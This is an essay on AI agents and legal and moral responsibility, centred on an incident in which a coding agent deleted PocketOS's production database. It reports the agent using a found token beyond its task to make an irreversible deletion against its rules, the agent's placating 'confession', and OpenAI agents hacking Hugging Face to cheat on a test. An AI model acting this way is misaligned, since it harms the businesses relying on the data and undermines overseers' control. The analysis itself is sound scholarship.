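# Should AI autonomy ever reduce human responsibility for harms?

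## What it means to reduce someone's responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A programmer might ask one to repair a fault in a company's booking system, and the agent will read files, run commands and change settings until the fault is gone. Occasionally an agent does damage in the process, through an act that nobody ordered or foresaw. The people who built it, installed it or gave it the task may then say they are less responsible than if they had done the damage themselves, because the agent acted on its own.

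Some philosophers think that harms caused by autonomous AI can leave nobody to blame, which they call a responsibility gap. California, however, has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The question is likely to come up more often as agents pass work to other agents. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes a case where one person gives a task to an agent, the agent spreads it over thousands of subagents, and no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards.

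Part of the disagreement is about words. "Responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm, and there are at least four ways to reduce each of them. These are easiest to tell apart in a real case.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live records those businesses depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

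The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. Its login details did not work, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. It found the API token it needed, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds the database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

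On Saturday morning people turned up to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The rental businesses had a chaotic weekend, but the loss was temporary. Railway's chief executive told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the records were back, apparently in full, by 27 April.

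Both sides agree that nobody asked for the deletion. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database." The two sides disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had blanket powers and that Railway gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access on offer, though he conceded that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious. By his description, most of the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can touch rather than what it can do there, so part of Crane's complaint still stands. Abdelwahab also conceded that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, whereas a deletion by the route the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to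 that route.

Crane stressed that the agent was running under written safety rules. The rule it later quoted to him forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting cloud storage is not a git command, so the rule's wording doesn't cover what happened, although its purpose plainly does.

Three roles recur in disputes like this. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. Here Anthropic developed the model and Anysphere developed the tool around it. PocketOS was both deployer and user, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, lists Crane himself as a deployer. Railway supplied what the agent broke but had no part in the AI.

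### Causing, deserving blame, explaining, paying

The deletion had many causes: the agent's command, the token in the wrong file, the missing confirmation step, and the decision to let an agent run unattended. Causing a harm does not by itself make something responsible for it, since a frayed wire can cause a fire. Often, so many people contribute to a harm that no one of them stands out. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to accident reports among the causes. It uses the term "many hands" for the problem that it is hard to say who was responsible for what when many people contributed.

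A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of moral blame for an act or its outcome. Causing the outcome is not enough. According to the same entry, most philosophers also require at least that the person had some control over the outcome through their conduct, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Crane's company clearly helped cause the harm by storing the token. Whether Crane deserves blame depends mostly on what he knew, or could have found out, about what the token could do.

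Owing an explanation is a lighter burden, and people who did nothing wrong can owe one. On that Saturday Crane owed his customers an explanation of where their bookings had gone, whoever was at fault. Railway published its explanation within days. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen nothing from Anysphere or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Someone who explains fully may be cleared of blame, so an explanation is worth demanding before anyone knows who is at fault.

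Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a sanction for it. Fault liability depends on intention or on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on fault. The claimant has to show the harm and its connection to the defendant, who is liable even if they were careful. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for the wrong of another, such as an employee, because of their relationship.

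A rental business that sued PocketOS for negligence would have to show that a careful company would not have left such a token unsecured. A claim against Anysphere would probably look different. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects some claimants to argue that an agent's design was defective because it lacked adequate guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, and expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, which opens with the PocketOS example, reports that courts have so far consistently pointed to the deployer as the party responsible for an AI system's acts. The firm admits that the cases are few, and law firms have a commercial interest in worrying deployers. But if the pattern holds, PocketOS, the agent's most obvious victim, would also be the most likely defendant in a suit by its own customers.

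Blame and liability can each exist without the other. A company can owe compensation under a strict liability rule for an accident that no amount of care would have prevented, and a person can deserve blame for a harm that no court will compensate. An argument that AI autonomy reduces someone's blame therefore does not show that it also reduces their liability, which would require a further argument about the law.

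### Acting without direction and understanding reasons

In computer science, "autonomy" usually means that a system can carry out complex tasks for long periods without human involvement. Moral philosophers more often mean that someone acts on their own authentic thoughts and motives and can control what they do, a difference the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. Using separate terms avoids confusing the two. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human direction. Engineers can increase or reduce it, and it implies nothing about free will. Moral agency is the capacity to understand and act on moral reasons, which makes it fitting to blame the agent itself. A two-year-old loose in a kitchen, for example, has a good deal of operational autonomy but not enough moral agency to be blamed for breaking plates.

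The PocketOS agent had plenty of operational autonomy, but the story became famous for an apparent sign of moral agency. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a reply that included the sentence "I violated every principle I was given," which Crane presented as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* was more skeptical, noting that AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and can lean towards whatever will placate the user. That seems a good reason to distrust the reply as evidence of how the deletion happened, let alone of remorse. It doesn't prove that no AI system could be a moral agent. Philosophers have not agreed on which capacities make human beings free to act, so they have no settled test to apply to software.

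Everyday descriptions of the incident mix the two meanings. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI". Both phrases are reasonable ways to report that no human directed the step. They can also be read as judgements of the agent's character, which suggest that it was to blame, but nothing in the record of the deletion establishes that.

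### Excuse, break, transfer and split

Someone who says "the AI did it on its own" may be offering an excuse, which admits a part in what happened but denies having the control or knowledge that blame requires. Crane offers one explicitly, saying "We had no idea" that a token for managing web domains could delete the database. Anthropic could say that it couldn't see what was in PocketOS's files and had no chance to step in during those nine seconds. The rental businesses would have the strongest excuse of anyone if a stranded traveller complained to them. An excuse depends on what the person offering it knew and could control, so it would be just as good or bad if a power surge had wiped the data. In law, an excuse is relevant to fault liability, which depends on care and foresight, but mostly doesn't affect strict liability, which applies regardless of them.

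An argument that the chain of causes broke works differently, because it can succeed even for someone who was careless. That person argues that a later event, which lawyers call a superseding cause, took over so completely that the earlier carelessness no longer counts as the legal source of the harm. PocketOS might admit that the token was in the wrong place but argue that the agent's unrequested search for it, and the deletion that followed, came in between. Railway might say much the same about its missing confirmation step. Whether an act by software can ever count as a superseding cause is legally contested.

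In practice, the parties mostly tried to transfer responsibility to another person or company. Crane called the incident a failure by both Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive placed the responsibility on the customer, saying the customer had "granted" the agent a token with full permissions. When critics online told Crane that he had allowed the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported.

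A contract can transfer responsibility in advance, so Anysphere had no need to join this argument in public. Its *Terms of Service* make the user responsible for "bearing all risks associated with" the tool's suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates that change in the terms to June 2025, ten months before the deletion. Under another clause, whoever switches on a feature that runs the agent's code without review assumes all the risks, including data loss. Crane did not say in his post whether PocketOS had switched it on. The terms also cap what Anysphere can owe a customer at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Model developers can do the same. The trade publication Reworked found that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims warranties on accuracy, and that they typically cap damages at a year's fees.

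A contract of this kind settles who pays only between the parties who accepted it, and the rental businesses never agreed to Anysphere's terms. It also does not change who is to blame. If Anysphere's design was reckless, it is still reckless when a clause makes PocketOS pay. Such clauses have very little to do with the agent's autonomy, since software companies could write them for a spreadsheet.

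The remaining possibility is to split responsibility with the AI itself, so that it takes a share that would otherwise fall on people. Sharing moral blame requires moral agency, and operational autonomy is not enough. Sharing liability would require some way to make software pay, and the PocketOS agent owned nothing. Any of the four companies could argue that the AI shares responsibility, but none quite did. Crane came closest when he published the confession, but even he wrote that this "isn't a story about one bad agent."

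American regulators have shown little patience with the idea. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a speech of 25 September 2026 in which Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of control, the logs later showed that it had done as instructed. That claim is too sweeping, because the PocketOS agent did break instructions, as Brinsa notes, though it used only access that was available to it. Farrar also recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents surprised their creators by hacking into the software platform Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. One can accept that agents do things they weren't told to do and still refuse to assign them a share of the blame.

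Each of these pleas can also serve either as a defence, which defeats the claim, or as a mitigating factor, which reduces the blame or penalty but leaves the claim standing. The same fact can do either, depending on how strong it is. If no reasonable customer could have discovered what the token was able to do, Crane's ignorance clears him of blame for storing it. If he could have found out by reading Railway's documentation for half an hour, his ignorance only makes the mistake easier to forgive. Mitigation has the most effect when the aim is to punish, because a judge can set a lower fine for an understandable error. It has much less effect when the aim is to compensate, because a rental business that lost a Saturday's trade lost the same amount however forgivable the error was. Under comparative fault rules, courts can still divide that amount among several defendants by their percentage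 of fault, but the total loss stays the same.

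## The argument from lack of control and foresight

Crane's excuse for storing the token was the ordinary one that he did not know what it could do. Some philosophers think that machines that learn give people a far better excuse. Even careful makers and operators cannot know what such a machine will do next or stop it in time, so it seems unfair to blame them for the results. Since the machine cannot deserve blame either, these philosophers conclude that nobody does.

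### Machines that change after they leave the factory

Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for what the machine does, unless it does something the manual doesn't provide for, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, they can blame the manufacturer. Matthias explains this by control, since operators can learn from the manual how the machine will behave and then decide what to do with it.

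On this argument, someone with less control over a machine "bears less or no responsibility" for what happens. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the view, and the vehicle drives into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician or anyone else. Society treats the loss as an accident and absorbs the cost.

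Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of it with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the fatal choice depended on pictures the vehicle collected after it landed.

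Matthias gives two similar everyday cases. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures them. In both cases the machine's operating rules changed during use, so Matthias thinks the manufacturer could not have predicted the result.

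The argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and knew, or should have known, what might follow.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine neither control nor foresee its particular acts.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when one of those acts causes harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

The claim about makers and operators rests on how such machines work. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can correct any of them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to test it on examples to find out how it behaves. If it also keeps learning by trial and error while in use, its maker has to let it make errors so that it can improve.

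Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Johnson (2014) points out in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, so a gap in blame need not leave victims without compensation.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the same reasoning to war. Suppose an aircraft directed by an AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible instead and rules out each candidate in turn.

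Sparrow argues that the programmers cannot be held responsible because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says that the system's autonomy breaks the connection between their work and its results. The commander who ordered the mission could be held responsible, but he would then sometimes be blamed for acts he could not control. The machine cannot be held responsible because there is no way to punish it. Matthias believed that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its practices. Sparrow instead concludes that sending such weapons into war is unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the people killed in it.

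Few people in this debate think that present machines can deserve blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the usual reasons: an autonomous system has no intentions, isn't sensitive to moral reasons, and cannot feel bad about what it has done, so blaming it would be like the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. The dispute is over whether the people involved can be cleared of blame as easily.

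Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them and understand too little to answer fully for what they do. The comparison is apt, but it may count against his argument. Most people would say an officer who gives a child a rifle is responsible for the civilians the child shoots. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, makes this point and asks why the same shouldn't apply to someone who deploys an autonomous weapon. The officer can't control the child once the fighting starts, but he knew he wouldn't be able to when he handed over the rifle.

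### Giving up control knowingly

In what philosophers call tracing, a person is responsible for an outcome they did not control because of an earlier choice they did control. The handbook chapter's main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, but knew about the risk of a seizure, could weigh it against the wish to drive, and got into the car anyway. Someone who releases or deploys a learning machine is often in a similar position.

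The chapter goes too far, though, when it concludes that people who take a risk are responsible for whatever comes of it. Every driver knows that driving can kill a cyclist, but a healthy driver who keeps to the speed limit does not deserve blame if a cyclist swerves under the wheels. The driver with epilepsy does, because that risk was unreasonable. Tracing shows that losing control does not by itself excuse a person, but whether the earlier choice deserves blame still depends on how large the risk was, why the person took it, and what precautions they took.

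It is harder to judge someone who never thought about the risk. Goetze describes a disagreement about this between the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and George Sher. Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an act the person knew was wrong. Sher holds that it can also be blameworthy if it comes from the beliefs and dispositions that make the person who they are. If an engineer leaves out a safety test because it never crosses her mind, Zimmerman would consider her blameless unless she had earlier done something she knew was wrong, such as skipping the training that covered the test. Sher might blame her even without such an act, if the lapse was typical of her.

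Much of what people call carelessness with software is probably like this, so the size of the gap depends a lot on who is right. But the engineer's case would be just as puzzling if she had designed a bridge. Oimann and Tollon argue more generally in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about machines corresponds to much older debates about responsibility.

Reduced control might still reduce blame without removing it. The handbook chapter compares a soldier who uses a pistol to kill a terrorism suspect with one who orders a drone to fire after it has searched for the suspect. The drone has identified the wrong man because of a manufacturing defect. The chapter suggests that most people would consider the soldier with the drone less responsible than the one with the pistol. That seems right, but the drone's autonomy isn't needed to explain it. The soldier relied on information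 he had reason to trust, and a false report from a human scout would have excused him to much the same extent.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The maker of the robot pet could not have predicted that it would gallop into that child on that day, but could easily have foreseen that a robot that experiments with its own gait might knock someone over. Philosophers call a particular event a token and a kind of event a type. Matthias's cases show that makers cannot foresee tokens, but blame for carelessness has only ever required foresight of types. For example, a builder who leaves a hole uncovered can be blamed for a fall without having known who would fall in.

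The handbook chapter argues that someone who travels in a self-driving car can't know when or where it will crash, but the kinds of accident it can have are limited and include hitting a cyclist. The chapter adds that a user who doesn't know these risks should have found out, just as a driver can't plead ignorance of the rule about red lights.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might have statistics, for example that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses them because they don't guarantee against error. That is true, but it matters only if the manufacturer has to predict the particular error. If the question is whether the manufacturer took enough care, the failure rate is what it needs to know. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling lifts without a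 proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main point for anyone deciding whom to blame.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly its type is described. Everyone can foresee that something will go wrong with a new machine, and if that were enough, no accident would ever be excusable. At the other extreme, nobody at PocketOS could have foreseen the exact steps that led to the deletion. A reasonable test is whether a careful person could use the description to decide what precautions to take. "Something will go wrong" fails this test, but "agents may use any password they can reach" passes, because a careful person would respond by keeping powerful passwords out of the agents' reach.

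Some harms will fail that test, and in those cases the original argument still has force. The handbook chapter acknowledges there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly argues that there is no gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they did not know it could.

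### Careful people and what they owe

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks defenders of the gap to say exactly when it occurs. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. Once it is moving, she can neither control it nor predict its behaviour, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame. Königs thinks that even Sparrow would have to agree, and that the same goes for anyone who is reckless or malicious. So a gap can occur only where people took proper care. He then asks what conduct would be blameworthy if a conventional machine did the damage, but blameless if an autonomous one did.

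The best argument that autonomy excuses people may be that it can hide a defect. Suppose that two engineers carry out the same inspection, one on a conventional machine and the other on a learning machine, and both miss a fault. A competent inspection would have found the fault in the conventional machine, but no known inspection would have found the one in the learning machine, so only the first engineer was careless. The learning machine's complexity reduces the second engineer's blame because it limits what a careful person could find out. But it also gives her a reason to limit the damage the machine can do. If she releases it without limits on the grounds that nobody can tell what is wrong with it, her ignorance is one of the reasons to blame her.

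In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that such critics underestimate the problem. In their example, a person drives a partly automated car that relies on software from several companies and data from other drivers, and more than one public agency oversees it. The car has an avoidable crash, yet everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse, because nobody could have predicted or prevented it alone. They call this a culpability gap. They think large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before learning machines did, but that AI makes them more common and harder to understand.

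They also describe three gaps that have little to do with blame. A doctor may be unable to explain to a patient why an AI system produced a diagnosis, and blaming a careless engineer would not give the patient that explanation. A government may rely on a private company's system that the public cannot examine. Engineers may focus so much on a system's technical benefits that they never consider their duty to prevent harm.

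Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they occur, are nothing to worry about. They would not lead people to stop taking care, as is usually feared, because a gap covers only people who did take care, and the careless still face blame and punishment. Champagne disagrees in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), arguing that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition, so nobody can consistently accept that gaps exist and be indifferent to them. Königs had already said that under such a definition he would deny that there are any gaps, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what "responsibility gap" means.

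Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit the harm their machines might do. Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine, because what it does has no causal link to its maker. He says it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But this applies only to what Champagne calls the "strict free-will-like version" of autonomy, and he says nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. He does not count a machine as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did. Training has a large influence on what today's AI agents do, so they are not truly autonomous by his standard. His use of Matthias's lift as an example also weakens the objection, since a lift that adapts to traffic has nothing resembling free will.

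Johnson questions whether technology could force a responsibility gap on people. Engineers and their funders choose whether to build machines that nobody can understand, and society chooses whether to accept that nobody answers for them. Johnson is right about accountability, in the sense of having to explain oneself and face consequences, because a rule can assign that duty to someone. But an engineer who took every reasonable precaution does not become culpable because a rule makes her answerable for the machine. Goetze accepts this and argues that computing professionals have a moral duty to take responsibility for harms their systems cause, even when they are not to blame for them.

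### The wish to punish someone

This may not satisfy victims. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that strict liability, vicarious liability or public insurance could compensate people whom robots injure, but that it is harder to satisfy the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer. Danaher cites evidence that this wish is deep and widespread. In one series of studies, people tended to fit punishments to how blameworthy the offender was, and some who said they favoured deterrence chose retribution in practice.

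As robots do more, they will cause more of the harms that people want to punish. The robots cannot deserve punishment, and Danaher thinks their makers usually won't either, for two reasons. First, he thinks retribution is appropriate only for people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and that ordinary negligence is too small a fault. Second, any blame the makers bear will be weak and spread over a large team. He calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

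Königs points out that if ordinary negligence never deserves retribution, then the machine's autonomy is not the reason nobody deserves it. A hospital that neglects its wiring and loses a patient in a fire would escape retribution on the same grounds. Autonomy could still widen the gap as agents take over more work, because a larger share of the damage could come from negligence alone, even if nobody's individual excuse gets any better. A person who deletes a company's records usually knows what they are doing and may deserve punishment, whereas if an agent deletes them, the only fault may be somebody's negligence.

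Daniel Tigard denies that any of this amounts to a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises his view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either we can trace responsibility to a human being, and somebody is responsible, or we can't, and the demand for somebody to be responsible is unfounded. This seems correct about blame, because if nobody is responsible, nobody escapes a punishment that they deserve. Danaher had conceded as much in 2016, but he thought that the frustrated wish to hold somebody responsible would still have effects, including a temptation to find a scapegoat, and scapegoating can ruin somebody's career even when the demand behind it is unfounded.

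### Choices with no right answer

Danaher later goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument is about tragic choices, his term for those in which no decision can satisfy every moral obligation. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, for example, has a duty to both. Even if she chooses for good reasons, she fails in one of those duties and may regret it for the rest of her life. Danaher thinks such choices are common, especially when public bodies divide scarce money among people with competing needs.

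Some people cope by persuading themselves that the choice was easy. Others accept the burden and risk harsh blame from everyone who would have chosen differently. People can also hand the choice to somebody else, such as an arbitrator, but then that person bears the burden. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at traumatic posts so that users are spared, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine could make the choice without distress. Danaher argues that to get this benefit, people have to accept the responsibility gap that comes with it and not look for a human to hold responsible for the result.

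The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for the outcome. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and something goes wrong, they are responsible because they chose to let the machine decide. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for delegating, but argues that delegating can be entirely justified even if the machine's allocation turns out badly. He adds that it was never fair to blame people for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

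That last reply is a strong defence of the managers, but it implies a different role for the machine. If the managers would not have deserved blame for making an honest choice themselves, the machine's autonomy hasn't reduced their blame. It has saved them from an ordeal, and perhaps from unfair criticism. These advantages give people a reason to use machines for some decisions.

For the argument to cover ordinary harms, the harmful act would also have to settle a real conflict between obligations. Somebody would have to have deliberately delegated that choice to a machine they had good grounds to think reliable, after openly asking whether the choice was tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it were worth the loss of human judgement. Danaher insists on safeguards of this sort, partly to stop companies from using machines to disguise their own part in a harm. He also suggests insurance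 funds to compensate people for serious harm that nobody anticipated.

The PocketOS deletion fails almost all of these tests. No duty to anyone required the agent to delete the bookings, and nobody had given it that decision to make. Even if using agents at all involves a conflict between efficiency and safety, a confirmation step or a separate backup would have relieved most of that conflict with little extra effort, which makes it hard to call the choice tragic.

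### What agents change

An AI agent's particular acts are harder to predict than those of Matthias's lift. A lift only controls where its cars go. An agent with access to a company's computers can do almost anything a programmer could do by typing, and its next step depends on the files and error messages it has just come across. Matthias observed that software agents act where their creators cannot see them, and that some machines work too fast for people to supervise. Both problems arise with an agent that can destroy a database in seconds, and they are worse with one that divides its task among thousands of subagents.

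However, the argument fits agents less well in one respect. The machines Matthias described kept learning after they were sold, so the manufacturer could never test the finished product. The models inside most of today's agents stop learning before release, although an agent may keep notes from one task to the next. A developer can therefore run the same model through many trial tasks and count how often it does something destructive. Trials will not reproduce every customer's files, but they can show what kinds of things go wrong and roughly how often.

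Once developers publish what they find, or incidents appear in the press or the AI Incident Database, other people can foresee those kinds of harm too. Developers can therefore use surprise as an excuse only for a limited time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could perhaps say that it had not expected agents to attack an outside platform to cheat on a test. A developer whose agents did the same today could not say so. Even if the agents took a completely different route, the kind of harm and the precautions against it would be familiar.

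Foresight of this sort depends on how many tasks the agent is given. In a made-up example, an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 tasks. A freelance programmer who gives it ten tasks a day has less than a 4% chance of seeing this in a year. For a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, the chance is about 97%. A developer whose customers run a million tasks a day should expect it ten times a day. None of them can predict which task will go wrong. The programmer might reasonably be surprised when one does, unless someone has passed on a warning, but the developer could have forecast how often it would happen.

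## When another agent's act breaks the chain of causes

Developers who could have foreseen a kind of harm can no longer claim to be surprised by it, but they can still argue that the agent's own act came between their work and the harm, and that this act was the real cause.

The best-known account of when such an argument succeeds is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But suppose the flames are about to go out when a stranger, acting independently, pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré think the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, even though the forest would have survived if the smoker had not thrown his cigarette.

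Their principle is that a later act relieves the earlier actor of responsibility if it is free, deliberate, informed and intended to cause the harm. The stranger with the petrol meets all these conditions and the breeze meets none, but many things that can come between a person and a harm meet only some.

### From a falling rock to an informed adult

A climber who carelessly kicks a rock loose is responsible if it injures a walker below, because the rock only carried his own movement down the hill. But events that no agent brings about can sometimes break the chain. Hart and Honoré imagine an attacker who knocks a man down just as a tree happens to fall on the spot and kill him. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death, because the tree's fall was a coincidence.

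A dog has some operational autonomy, since nobody chooses its every move. Yet a man who sets his dog on a visitor is responsible for the bites, much as if he had hit the visitor with a stick. The dog may learn that biting brings punishment, but it cannot consider whether the visitor deserves to be bitten, so the blame does not shift from the man to the dog.

Small children understand more than dogs, but still too little for their acts to break the chain of causes. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, even though the boy had acted on his own. He had no idea what laudanum does.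 For much the same reason, an officer who arms a child soldier cannot escape responsibility by blaming the child.

If the nurse had given the dose herself, she would have acted as a sane adult who did not know she was poisoning anyone. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent and treat whoever deceived her as the killer.

A deceived adult can still be to blame, however. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) describes a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, an armed robber known for taking revenge, and Omar shoots Mouzone. Unlike the nurse, who would have been mistaken about what she was doing, Omar knows he is killing a man. He is mistaken only about whether he has a grievance, so he is to blame as well as Stringer. According to Blomberg, American courts could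 convict Stringer of instigating the murder, and German courts could convict both men as perpetrators of it.

An informed adult's free choice can completely break the chain of causes. The jurist Glanville Williams, whom Blomberg quotes, requires the later actor to be old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and free from pressure created by the first actor. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this idea to a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who then injected himself and died. The judges held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug. The supplier was still guilty of supplying it, because a break in the chain relieves a person of responsibility for the later harm but not for the wrong they had already done.

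### Superseding causes in court

In American civil law, the nearest equivalent to Hart and Honoré's principle is the doctrine of superseding cause. Its standard statements are in the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which courts often follow. Courts that follow the second Restatement (1965) decide whether a later event relieves the defendant of liability by considering, among other things, whether the event was extraordinary, whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant had created, and how culpable the later actor was.

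Deliberate crimes are good candidates for breaking the chain of causes. But if the defendant was negligent precisely because somebody might act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. For example, a landlord who knows about local burglaries and leaves the street door without a lock may be liable to a tenant whom a burglar attacks. The burglar acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, but the landlord was negligent because a burglar might get in. Hart and Honoré accepted liability in such cases, although they would say the landlord gave the burglar an opportunity and did not cause the attack.

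The third Restatement (2010) replaced most of this with a single test that limits liability to harms resulting from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–AI Interactions* (2017) cites a similar formula from an American casebook. Under this approach, a "superseding cause" is mostly a label for a harm that fell outside those risks.

That rules out the argument PocketOS might have made that the agent's act broke the chain of causes from its misplaced token. Leaving a powerful password in an ordinary file is careless because somebody or something might find and use it, as the agent did. Railway's missing confirmation step is similar, since such steps exist to prevent unintended deletions. The same reasoning would apply whether the agent was more like a dog or a burglar.

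English law seems to be heading the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The statement doesn't bind courts, but Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* predicts it will be highly influential.

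Under the taskforce's approach, a human's decision to misuse an AI usually breaks the chain of causes, whereas an AI's own decision usually does not. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers may stab people but is not generally liable when one does. Developers and deployers would be liable for a criminal's misuse only if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if they could and should have prevented the misuse.

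The reasons for this contrast are less clear than the result. Freshfields reports that the taskforce considers an AI's autonomous acts "closer in substance to human decisions", which seems to favour treating them as breaking the chain. The opposing worry is that there may be nobody else to hold legally responsible. That is a good policy reason to keep the developer or deployer liable, but it doesn't establish what caused the harm. A court that relied on it would be deciding who should pay, much as California's legislature did when it targeted "independent cause" arguments by statute.

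### Innocent agents without a guilty mind behind them

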